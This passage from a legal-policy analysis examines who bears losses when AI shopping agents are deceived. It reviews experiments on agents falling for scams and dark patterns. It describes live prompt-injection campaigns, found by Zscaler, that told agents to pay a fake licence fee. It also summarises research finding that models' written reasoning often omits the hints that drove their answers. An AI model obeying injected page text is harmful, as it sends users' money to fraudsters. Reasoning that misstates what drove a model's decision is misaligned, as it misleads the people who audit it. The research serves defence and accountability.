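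Question 15 does not mention the scam refund rules, which are the responsibility of the Payment Systems Regulator until its planned merger into the FCA. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) scheduled a formal consultation on those rules for December 2026, though it might still adjust the scope. The two reviews affect each other. If the Treasury decides that a standing permission makes everything an agent does authorised, more victims will have to depend on the scam rules, and they will get no refund if those rules still require a deceived consumer. If it decides instead that a payment caused by tampering with an agent is unauthorised, victims in the hidden-instruction case will no longer need the scam rules. Victims in the false-fact case still will, because the agent did what Ana had allowed it to do.

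## Whether AI agents are misled by the same things as people

The average-consumer test and the German courts' test, which imagines a human clerk in the computer's place, both judge the treatment of software by how a person would have reacted. That works only if people and AI agents fall for the same tricks. Researchers have been testing this since 2025, mostly on mock or copied websites. Their results suggest that people and agents are often misled by the same plain lies and less often by the same manipulative designs, while hidden instructions work only on software.

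### Fake shops

The experiment closest to Ana's false-fact case is *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers fake shops, rental listings, investment schemes and other online scams. It rebuilt 363 scam websites, most of them from pages that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported, and gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as booking a rental or buying a course. The agents paid or handed over the details the scam was designed to collect in 492 of 2,262 attempts, or about 22%. The rate varied a lot between the AI models running the agents, and it was higher on sites like Ana's fake shop, which take money for something they cannot or will not supply.

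| AI model | All scams | Goods or services that never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% |

The agents completed nearly every task on 53 legitimate websites that the researchers built in the same way, so they were not avoiding scams by refusing to buy anything. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that required a payment, but only 2% of those that required passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

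In one respect the test was easier than real shopping. Wu and colleagues made sure that each site showed a sign of fraud before the point of payment, because an agent cannot detect what a page does not show. On about half the sites they had to add the sign themselves. One rental site, for example, asked for a $150 deposit to a private person and stated that it would not count towards the rent. Real fraudulent sites may show no such sign. If Ana's shop shows only a fridge, a price and the words "in stock", a person and an agent both have very little to go on. The results fit this, because the sites that fooled the most agents looked like ordinary shops and asked for an ordinary payment. The researchers did not test people, so we can't tell whether 22% is better or worse than human shoppers would do.

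The agents' mistakes were often unlike a human victim's. In 220 of the 492 failures, the agent named a risk specific to the site before paying. Agents that gave a reason for going ahead usually cited the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval of any unexpected fee within it. Ana's "at most £600" could easily cause that mistake. When asked directly whether each site was a scam, the agents correctly identified 97% of the scam sites, and 95% of the sites that had fooled them earlier.

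As *Renault* suggests, a warning that the agent noted and ignored should not defeat a claim for deceit. But a visible sign of fraud could weaken Ana's claim under consumer law, because a shop that displays its bad terms can argue that the average consumer would have read them and left. If that argument succeeds, the law would treat the page as harmless even though it misled Ana's agent.

For three of the models, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request warning that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying. The failure rate on payment tasks fell from 34% to 2%, and the agents completed only slightly fewer legitimate purchases. Two other results are mildly reassuring about the test's realism. Telling the agents that the payments were real made almost no difference. Some agents speculated in their output that they were in a test (Gemini 3.8 Flash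 did so in 70% of its attempts), but excluding all such attempts changed no model's failure rate by more than eight percentage points.

### Manipulative design, with people for comparison

A dark pattern can be a false statement, such as an invented review, or just an awkward layout, such as a pre-ticked box for insurance. Two studies from 2025 tested people and agents on the same websites and reached opposite conclusions.

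*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, each on a website with one dark pattern. The researchers generated 600 of the websites and copied 100 from the live web. Two hundred people did a share of the tasks with the same instructions as the agents. On the generated sites, the dark patterns worked on people in 31% of attempts and on agents in 60% to 79%, depending on the model and the software around it. On the copied sites, the figures were 33% for people and 55% to 71% for agents. The agents completed almost every task when the researchers removed the dark patterns from the generated sites, so the tasks were not too hard for them.

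*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 people and five agents on dark patterns inserted into 55 live websites, including those of Amazon and IKEA. People avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time and the agents 62% to 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 29 people, 25 thought the dark patterns came from the websites themselves.

People fell for roughly a third of the tricks in both studies. The results for agents differed between the studies, although both tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the gap seems to come from a few kinds of trick.

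| Trick | Study | People who fell for it | Agents that fell for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Guo and colleagues | 82% | 85–92% |
| Pre-selected options | Guo and colleagues | 56% | 63–87% |
| Confusing wording | Guo and colleagues | 53% | 48–66% |
| Added costs or items | Cuvin and colleagues | 55% | 50–86% |
| Time pressure | Cuvin and colleagues | 23% | 50–88% |
| False popularity | Cuvin and colleagues | 18% | 60–94% |
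| False popularity | Guo and colleagues | 9% | 6–7% |

Tricks that conceal something catch people and agents alike. False popularity, by contrast, worked on most agents in one study and hardly any in the other. A likely reason is that Guo and colleagues used it to promote extras the user had not asked for, such as a free trial, which an agent could decline by clicking "No, thanks". Cuvin and colleagues often left the choice of product open. One task was to buy the "best" air fryer, so a claim about an air fryer was relevant to the task. Given two air fryers at the same price, one agent chose the one with a higher crossed-out price because it was supposedly on sale. If this explanation is right, agents are good at declining extras but bad at doubting claims about the products they were sent to buy. Ana would then be at risk, because her agent has to choose between fridges.

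Neither study shows how often people and agents lose money in real shops. The human participants were not spending their own money, and those in Guo and colleagues' study were young, well educated and shopped online every week. Earlier studies suggest that older and less educated shoppers are easier to manipulate, so a more typical group might have done worse compared with the agents.

How easily an agent is misled also depends on how it reads a page. In the test by Guo and colleagues, agents that worked only from screenshots clicked on about a third of the pop-up advertisements, often because the button to close them was hard to see. Agents that also read the page's code clicked on at most 7%, compared with 14% for people. The screenshot agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. They fell for 16%, compared with 40% for people and 31% to 55% for the code-reading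 agents, in some cases because the software had marked the button but not the small "Advertisement" label above it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied why people and AI agents fall for dark patterns. They tested six agents on 16 kinds of dark pattern, then compared the best agent with people. People fell for the patterns through habit and mental shortcuts. The agents often didn't notice them, and even when their output mentioned one, they tended to put finishing the task first, much like the agents in *ScamWorld*. An agent supervised by a person avoided more dark patterns, but the supervisors' attention narrowed and some still got through. An approval screen would therefore help Ana, but it would not make her safe.

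### Influence without a false statement

The steering case depends on whether the arrangement of true information changes what an agent buys. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings for products such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. They asked agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose one product, and randomly varied the positions, prices, ratings and badges. Each model made nearly 4,000 choices. Because the changes were random, they must have caused the differences in what the agents chose.

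All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, and they were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers in earlier research. But position also strongly affected their choices. All three favoured the top row, while GPT-4.1 also preferred the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. A place in the top row made up for a roughly doubled price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but for an increase of only about 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ana's £590 fridge costs 31% more than the £450 one, so a good position might have been enough to sell it with either of the first two models.

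An "Overall Pick" badge also raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Instructing the agents to ignore position did little. The effects persisted when the agents received the products as a plain list of data instead of a web page, so agents that connect directly to a shop's systems would probably show them too.

People also favour the top of a page and products with badges. Allouah and colleagues did not test people on the same pages, so their experiment cannot show how much of this behaviour is specific to software. It does suggest that low-stock warnings work on people but not on agents. Earlier studies found that people buy more when a page warns that stock is low. In the mock shop, labels such as "Only 3 remaining" had no clear effect on two models and made the third less likely to choose the product. But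 Cuvin and colleagues found that time-pressure tricks, some of which were pop-ups urging the visitor to buy a particular product, did work on agents, so the exception may be narrow.

The study also tested a tactic very close to the one used by the seller of the £590 fridge. The researchers gave an AI model a product's listing and its rivals' sales figures, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features. The new description made no significant difference in three-quarters of the tests. In the rest, the gains were often large, including 24 percentage points for a phone cover when Gemini 2.5 Flash was buying and 22 for a mousepad when GPT-4.1 was. This was a single attempt, and a seller could make hundreds. The experiment can't show whether the new wording would also have swayed people, or whether buyers ended up with worse products. Both questions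 matter to Ana, because her complaint is that her agent bought the wrong fridge.

The timing of an offer can sway an AI agent, whatever the offer says. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors by exchanging messages with agents for competing businesses. When identical businesses made offers, the customers' agents accepted the first one 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price. No consumer law prohibits a fast reply, and such a ban would make little sense, so the remedy probably lies with whoever designs the agent or the marketplace.

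### Hidden instructions

Security researchers have found hidden instructions to AI agents on live websites. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. One site posed as documentation for programmers and told visiting agents to pay $3 for a licence. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and told agents to treat it as the official site. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* mentions a separate discovery of ten such instructions on the live web.

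Zscaler built an agent that could make payments in a safe test environment and ran it with 26 AI models. Four of them paid the $3. In a separate test of the fake DeBank site, two of the 26 judged it genuine, each under different conditions, and none did when the researchers also supplied the real site for comparison. The agent had no spending limit, and the researchers tested only one page that asked for money, so 4 out of 26 is not a general success rate. It is not known whether the campaign ever took money from a real user's agent. The fraudster's account had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier attacks.

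The law can deal with these two real examples more easily than with the bare command "Pay this account", because a claimant or prosecutor could point to a false statement of fact in both. The first falsely said that the visitor needed to pay for a licence, and it showed human visitors the same offer. The second lied about who ran the site. Two campaigns are too few to establish a pattern, but a pattern would be unsurprising, because a fraudster who wants an agent to pay has to make the payment look like part of its task, and that usually takes a false claim.

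### Whether newer models are harder to mislead

In 2025 tests, newer models were better at resisting plain lies in product descriptions. Bansal and colleagues let businesses in their experimental market claim fake awards, invent reviews or spread scare stories about rivals. GPT-4o, from 2024, sent these businesses extra payments, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. When businesses instead used instructions aimed at the software, they often captured all of the weaker models' payments, and the strongest version still worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that resisted lies could still show poor judgement in other ways, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time under some conditions.

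Newer models also made fewer simple shopping errors. Allouah and colleagues offered agents products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated product 72% of the time, and GPT-4.1 about 15%.

Newer models have improved much less at resisting dark patterns. In the test by Cuvin and colleagues, dark patterns on the generated sites worked in 79% of attempts on GPT-4o and 71% on GPT-5. On the copied sites, the rates were 71% and 70%. Within one family of open models, 74% of the dark patterns worked on the largest version and about 40% on the smallest. More of them also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers let it reason for longer. With little reasoning, it dismissed a pop-up urging it to buy a certain air fryer, but with more, it closed the pop-up and later treated it as a sign that the product was worthwhile.

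Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Their comparison by model size is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the smallest model completed only 12% of its tasks and may often have failed before the trick could work. The air fryer example is stronger evidence, since an agent that takes in more of a page also takes in more of the seller's persuasion.

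The 2026 results can't simply be added to this trend, because *ScamWorld* used different tricks and did not include the older models. Several of its six models are also cheaper versions, and their makers' strongest models might do better. The four models that paid in Zscaler's test were two of Meta's from 2024 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so age alone does not explain which models were deceived. A court that relied on a 2025 figure could easily be wrong about the agent a customer used a year later.

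### What this means for a legal test

A legal test that imagines a human reader works for lies that fool people and agents alike, but it is less reliable when a lie fools one more often than the other. In an experiment by Cuvin and colleagues, false popularity claims worked on most agents but only 18% of people, so a judge might reasonably doubt that they would mislead an average consumer. UK law avoids that particular problem by banning fake reviews outright, which is an argument for lists of banned practices.

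The hypothetical clerk in the German test could fit AI agents better if he shared the machine's limitations, but a court would have to decide which machine's limitations to give him. A clerk who saw only screenshots would miss the button that closes a pop-up, and one who read the code might miss the label on an advertisement.

Busch doubted that anyone knows enough to define an average agent, and the experiments mostly support that. Of the 363 sites in *ScamWorld*, 186 fooled none of the six models and 13 fooled all of them. It would hardly matter for those sites which agent a court chose as typical, but the other 164 fooled some models and not others. On 105 tasks, models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Adding one sentence of warning to the user's request would have changed many of the results. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched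 from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview version with the official release.

A regulator could instead test the page without defining a typical agent. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) gives agents the same task twice, changing only whether the chart is honest or misleading. The regulator could likewise give several common agents a shop's page and an honest version of it, and treat a large difference in what they buy as evidence that the page misleads software. It would still have to decide how large a difference is too large. The method suits false statements best, because the honest version is easy to write. But every statement on the page for the £590 fridge is true, so the fairest comparison might be the page as it was before the seller began rewriting it for AI agents.

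## How to prove what an AI agent relied on

Testing a shop's page on several agents can show that the page tends to mislead software, but Ana has to prove that a false statement led her own agent to make one particular purchase. Even if judges accept that software can rely on a statement, she could lose for lack of evidence, much as SKAT struggled without a witness who could explain how it had designed its refund process.

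### Why nobody can read the reason off the model

In *Renault v Fleetpro*, it was easy to establish what the computer relied on, because a programmer could have pointed to the rule that applied the pilots' discount. The Law Commission contrasts rule-based systems, whose developers supply the rules, with modern AI models, which learn from data. An expert can read a rule-based system's rules and predict the result.

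An AI model's response to a page comes from an enormous calculation, not from a readable rule such as "buy if the item is in stock". The Law Commission calls the difficulty of explaining the result "opacity". One cause is that developers keep the details of valuable models secret. In the Wisconsin case *State v Loomis*, a judge sentenced an offender based partly on a risk score whose maker treated its method as a trade secret, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Another cause is that even the people who built a model may be unable to explain a particular output.

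The opacity of AI systems can hurt either side in a dispute. The Law Commission gives the example of an official who uses AI to decide a spousal visa application and must not consider the applicant's hair colour. It may be especially hard to show that the system ignored hair colour. A fake shop trying to rebut the presumption of inducement would have the same difficulty showing that the agent ignored its false claims.

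### What the agent's written reasoning is worth

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent's log may include it. A line such as "in stock at £600, so I will buy it here" would help Ana's lawyer, but it is good evidence only if the reasoning is faithful, which is researchers' term for reasoning that reflects what actually produced the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning shows what it relied on by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. In another experiment, a model received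 a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote several steps of arithmetic ending in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

Those models date from early 2025, and others do better. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. These were exam questions, so the rates for shopping could be quite different.

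Some researchers think such tests are too harsh. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes Zaman and Srivastava's objection that the reasoning may leave out an influential cue because it is incomplete, not because it is unfaithful. That is a fair defence of the models, but if the log leaves out the statement that led to the payment, Ana has no written evidence of reliance, whatever the reason for the omission.

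A model's reasoning also seems to be a better guide to what it relied on when the task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research finding that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but can be "performative" when the answer is already fixed. Choosing between two fridges is probably easy for a current model, so its reasoning about that choice may be less reliable evidence than its reasoning about a hard maths problem.

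Courts need not ignore the log, since people also give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), an English judge recommended relying on documents and known facts over witnesses' recollections. The written reasoning is probably most useful as a lead. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a check in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. If the log gives the stock level as the reason, an expert can rerun the purchase without that information.

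### Running the purchase again

An expert can return an AI agent to nearly the same situation repeatedly with no memory of its earlier visits, which is impossible with a human shopper. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that restores an agent to a chosen point in its task, changes one thing, such as the text of a web page, and lets the agent continue many times. Repeated runs are needed because the agent may act differently each time, even from the same starting point. Shah has checked the method on artificial examples with known answers. A cheaper method is to have another AI model read the log and pick out the step that caused the failure, but the best result on one standard test was only about 14% correct.

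Researchers already use trials to study what shopping agents rely on. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models, typically adding a sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" to one of two product pages. They also analysed the agents' written reasoning, but they consider the trials more reliable evidence of what caused the choices.

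Suppose an expert replays Ana's purchase 100 times with the words "in stock" on the page and 100 times without them, changing nothing else. The agent buys in 62 runs with the statement and 41 without it (these numbers are invented). The statement makes a difference, but Ana needs to know how likely it is, given that her agent did buy, that it would not have bought without the statement. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity.

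The two purchase rates don't determine this probability, because no single run can show what would have happened both with and without the statement. One can think of each run as a roll of the dice that fixes what the agent would do in either case. Out of 100 rolls, 62 lead to a purchase with the statement and 41 lead to one without it. If all 41 are among the 62, the agent would have bought anyway in 41 cases, and only 21 of the 62 purchases depended on the statement. This gives the minimum:

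(0.62 − 0.41) / 0.62 ≈ 34%

The maximum comes from assuming as little overlap as possible. There are 59 rolls in which the agent would not buy without the statement, and all 59 could be among the 62 purchases:

0.59 / 0.62 ≈ 95%

Civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. The replay can't settle that, because it only places the probability between 34% and 95%. With 100 runs of each kind, chance means the true gap between the purchase rates could be anywhere from about 7 to 35 percentage points, and 1,000 runs of each would narrow that to about 17 to 25. But even if the expert knew both rates exactly, the probability could still be anywhere from 34% to 95%.

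The probability that the words "in stock" caused the purchase seems unlikely to exceed 50%, so Ana should not assume that it is near the middle of the range. For it to exceed 50%, the words would have to stop the agent from making a purchase it would otherwise have made in more than 10 of the 100 rolls. That is possible, since models sometimes react oddly to small changes in wording. Tian and Pearl show that if a statement never stops a purchase in this way, the probability is exactly the minimum. On that assumption, Ana has a 34% chance of being right about the cause, so she loses.

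Different results would settle the question, as these invented examples show.

| Purchases in 100 runs with the statement | Purchases in 100 runs without it | Probability that the statement was necessary | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 41 | 34% to 95% | Undecided |
| 62 | 10 | 84% to 100% | Yes |
| 95 | 60 | 37% to 42% | No |

The minimum is above 50% whenever the statement more than doubles the purchase rate. Courts have used a similar doubling test for diseases. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), the High Court rejected women's claims that newer contraceptive pills had caused their blood clots, because it found that the pills multiplied the risk by only about 1.7. In the first row of the table, the statement multiplies the purchase rate by about 1.5. Tian and Pearl's calculation supports the doubling test as a way to prove a claim, but a claimant who falls short of it may still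 be right.

### What to change in the replay

The result depends heavily on what the expert puts in place of the false statement. Deleting "in stock" fits the comparison in *SKAT*. The *Renault* comparison is with correct information, so the expert would replace "in stock" with "we have no fridge". Very few agents would then buy, and the result could easily be 10 purchases instead of 41. Ana could therefore win under *Renault* but get an undecided result under *SKAT*.

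If the shop told several lies, the expert should also run a version without any of them. Suppose the page falsely says that a fridge is in stock and will arrive tomorrow. An agent might buy just as often when either claim is removed, because the other is enough to persuade it. Removing only one lie at a time would then suggest that neither mattered.

An inconclusive result could still be enough for Ana in England, because a range from 34% to 95% seems too wide to rebut the presumption of inducement. It would also help US prosecutors in a wire fraud case, since the difference between 62 purchases and 41 is strong evidence that the lie was material.

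In the steering case, measuring the wording's effect as a price difference is more useful than a yes-or-no result. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, added one sentence to the description of one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the AI model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, each of six types of wording led the model to choose the product at least 95% of the time, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A similar test could estimate how much of the £140 difference between Ana's two fridges the seller's wording accounts for. The more expensive fridge costs 31% more, so one sentence might not explain the whole gap, although an entire page written for AI models might.

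Buecheler and colleagues also put the altered product first in exactly half of their trials, because models tend to favour the first option. An expert replaying one actual purchase should keep the products in their original order, both with and without the statement. Otherwise the replay might measure the effect of the order rather than the effect of the statement.

### Old models and missing pages

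Shah's method requires the agent's exact instructions, the descriptions of the tools it could use and its full message history to replay a decision faithfully. Losing some of this can change the result a lot. In the trials by Cherep and colleagues, persuasive sentences raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by an average of 13 percentage points when the two products could differ in price and rating, but by 53 points when price and rating were the same. An expert who has the fake shop's page but not the rival offers may therefore get the wrong result. Leaving out information about the user can also change the result, because telling the agent that its user distrusted expert recommendations almost removed the effect of the persuasive sentences.

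The history can also make the evidence stronger. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes that facts measured before the event narrow the range of possible answers. Suppose Ana's log shows that her agent had already rejected two shops because they had sold out. The expert could start every run from that point and might find 90 purchases with the statement and 20 without it. The probability that the statement was necessary for the purchase would then be at least 78%.

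The model may have changed by the time of the trial. Providers update their models and withdraw old ones, and a replay on a newer version tests a different agent. Even an unchanged model with its randomness setting at zero can give different results on a provider's servers, because rounding differences depend on how the servers group requests. Shah reproduced runs exactly with a model on a local machine. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve its publicly released models, which makes later tests possible, but a court would still need access to them.

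The expert would also need a copy of the shop and a simulated payment system, because repeating the real purchase 62 more times would send the fraudster another £37,200.

### Who holds the logs

Ana probably has very little of this material. The provider may store the agent's instructions and actions, but the Law Commission points out that several companies can contribute to one AI system. The firm that sold Ana the agent may use another company's model, and each company may hold part of the record. The fake shop controlled the original page and has a strong reason to delete it.

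If a provider hides the agent's reasoning and shows Ana only a final message, she may miss the best clue to what happened. Young's keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The provider may not want to reveal that its product was easy to fool, especially if [the law might make it pay](#).

UK data protection law lets Ana request a copy of her personal data, which she should usually receive within a month. The copy should include her instructions and purchases, but may not include the fake shop's text or the model's reasoning. If she sued, an English court would normally treat a £600 dispute as a small claim. The ordinary rules on disclosing documents don't apply to small claims, and she could recover at most £750 for an expert's fee. A replay is therefore more realistic for a regulator, or for a bank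 with hundreds of customers who paid the same shop, than for Ana.

### Signed mandates

Payment companies are building better records, mainly to prove what the user authorised. As announced in September 2025, Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a user sign an "intent mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy and within what limits. If she is present at the checkout, she signs a "cart mandate" for the exact items and price. A separate payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an AI agent was involved. The signatures are digital, so anyone with the right software can check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since.

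The card networks have similar schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an approved agent sign its messages to a shop, so the shop can tell it from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent its own substitute card number, with limits on how the number can be used. Mastercard has since added Verifiable Intent, a record that links the cardholder, her instructions and the resulting purchase.

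These records would help Ana most in the hidden-instruction case. A signed mandate for a fridge is good evidence that she never authorised a £600 payment to a stranger, so she would not need to prove why the agent paid. She would lose that advantage if the hidden text instead made the agent buy a worthless "fridge" from the thief, because that payment would match the mandate.

In the false-fact case, a mandate could work against her, because the bank can produce her signature as proof that she consented. The mandate does not record whether the words "in stock" affected the agent's decision. The seller's signature on the cart would at least be good evidence of what it offered and at what price, though a fake shop might have signed under a stolen identity.

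A mandate is no more useful in the steering case, because both the £450 and £590 fridges are within the limit. The same is true of Riedl and Desai's disloyal agent, because the user's signature cannot show that the provider's deal with the seller influenced the agent's choice.

### Registered agents

Some lawyers want to go further and register the agents themselves. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can show that an agent existed and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly granted the authority. Their system would link each agent, through a registry, to an identified person or company and give it a credential that limits what it can do. The system would check each act against those limits and record it. If the agent reached a limit, the system could refer the decision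 to a person.

Registration would be useful when nobody knows whose agent made a purchase. It could also prevent some hidden instructions from working, because the system would block a payment outside the agent's limits. But it would not show why the agent chose one permitted shop over another. The record might also be used against Ana. Blycha and colleagues want it to stop people who deploy agents from claiming that they never contemplated what the agent did, and the purchase from the fake shop was the kind she had permitted.

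A registry or payment scheme could collect better evidence of reliance if it also stored the page as the agent received it, the competing offers, the agent's instructions and the model version, which are needed to replay the agent's decision. The agent could save these automatically with each receipt. That would create a detailed record of people's shopping, so the provider would need to protect it and delete it after the deadline for disputes. The provider would also have to keep the old model available for as long as it kept the receipts, so that an expert could run the replay.

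## Who should bear the loss when an AI agent is deceived

Better logs may show why Ana's agent paid, but they won't bring back her £600 if the fraudster has vanished. The loss then falls on someone who did nothing dishonest, whether that is Ana, her agent's provider, one of the banks, the card network or, in some cases, a shop.

In the English case *Lickbarrow v Mason* (1787), Mr Justice Ashhurst said that when one of two innocent people must suffer for a third person's wrong, the loss should fall on whoever enabled the wrong. This principle gives no clear answer for AI agents because several parties enabled the fraud. Ana delegated the purchase, the provider supplied the software, one bank sent the money and another gave the thief an account.

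### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a judge, offered a more useful test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that, regardless of who was to blame, the law should put a loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to take the precaution. He called this party the cheapest cost avoider.

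Suppose AI agents make 1,000 purchases of £600 each, and ten go to fake shops, so users lose £6,000. The table uses invented numbers to compare three precautions.

| Precaution | Cost | Bad payments stopped | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider runs an automatic scam check | £100 | 7 of 10 | £4,200 | £4,100 |
| Users approve every purchase | £1,000 | 5 of 10 | £3,000 | £2,000 |
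| Banks screen every payment | £500 | 4 of 10 | £2,400 | £1,900 |

The provider can prevent losses most cheaply here, but £1,800 of losses remain after it runs its check. If the banks' screening still stops 40% of those, it saves £720 for £500 and is worth doing. If users still catch half, they save £900 at a cost of £1,000, so their checks are not worth doing. The law should therefore give both the provider and the banks a reason to act, but a rule that put the whole loss on the provider would give the banks none.

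The test works only if the party that pays can foresee the cost and act to reduce it. It also doesn't account for who can afford the loss. £600 may be most of Ana's monthly rent, while a bank can spread it across millions of customers. Calabresi treated spreading losses as a separate goal, and pursuing it often means placing the loss on a different party than the test would.

### The case for and against each candidate

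The argument for leaving the loss with Ana is that she picked the agent and set its limit before the fraudster appeared, and could have insisted on approving each payment. If somebody else always pays, she has little reason to prefer a careful agent to a cheap and reckless one. But she can't easily test whether an agent falls for scams, and an agent she has to supervise saves her little time. Her approval might not have helped either, since the sites that fooled the most agents in the ScamWorld tests looked like ordinary shops.

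The provider can protect all its users with one change. In the same tests, a one-sentence warning stopped most of the scam payments. The provider also influences which shops its users find. RUSI gives the example of Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose website closed after the company went into administration in January 2026. Fraudsters set up copies of the site, and in June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its shopping answers.

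The case against making the provider bear the loss is that fraudsters will adapt, so a warning that worked in a test may work less well once they design pages to get around it. It may also be hard to identify the provider. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* points out that an AI company, a payments app, a digital wallet and others may all take part in one payment, and each may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary. Ana may even have built the agent herself, as Mills expects more people to do (*AI and the future of retail financial services*, 2026).

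The thief's bank opened his account and may see money arrive from dozens of strangers and leave within minutes, while Ana's bank sees an ordinary payment to a shop. Freshfields suggests that banks could also use the customer's original instruction and the agent's identity token to spot suspicious payments, but someone would have to send them that information.

Banks have no control over the agent. In October 2026 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers about "rogue agents" and the risks of a "liability transfer", according to RUSI. Making banks pay could also make agents less useful. Mills expects that if a regulated firm can't tell who is liable for an outside agent's mistakes, it will ask the customer to confirm every step.

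Card networks can change the incentives of everyone who uses them. In October 2015 the main US networks moved the cost of many counterfeit-card frauds onto the shop's side or the card issuer's, whichever had not adopted chip technology. They could similarly charge losses to whoever let an unregistered agent buy. But this would give the networks a lot of power over which agents can shop, and their rules don't cover bank transfers.

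An honest merchant could reasonably bear the loss when a hidden instruction in a customer review on its site makes Ana's agent order a freezer there. The merchant can remove invisible text from its reviews, and it can resell a returned freezer more easily than Ana can. But if the text was on another website, the merchant could not have prevented the order. Ashurst expects merchants and payment firms to face more refund requests and chargebacks when agents fail. Merchants that have to pay for losses caused by other people's agents may refuse to accept orders from them, and Pinsent Masons reports that eBay has already restricted some agents.

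### What happened when British banks had to pay

The UK's refund rule for authorised push payment (APP) scams, in force since October 2024, is the best available evidence of what happens when the law moves a loss from victims to companies. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule.

The consultancy collected monthly data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It also received 15 survey responses and held 25 interviews. The rule applied to every firm at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, so the evaluation compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the rule. It left out the months between because firms were already preparing.

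Victims often take months to report a scam, so figures for recent periods understate losses. To correct for this, the consultancy dated each scam by when it happened and counted only losses that victims reported within six months. After adjusting for a summer peak, it estimated that losses were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower under the rule. Losses per £1 million sent fell from £181 to £116.

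Industry figures for APP losses rose in 2025, but they count claims when banks close them, so they include many older scams. Older scams may also explain part of the 22% rise in the first half of 2026, but the evaluation's data ends in September 2025, so a real increase since then is possible.

The best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that firms with more to lose improved more. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Some of this gap would probably have appeared without the rule, because firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve and those with weak controls had more room to catch up. But the interviews also support the rule as the cause. One firm said its new exposure led to a review by the chief executive, new fraud-detection models and a system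 for holding risky payments, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast.

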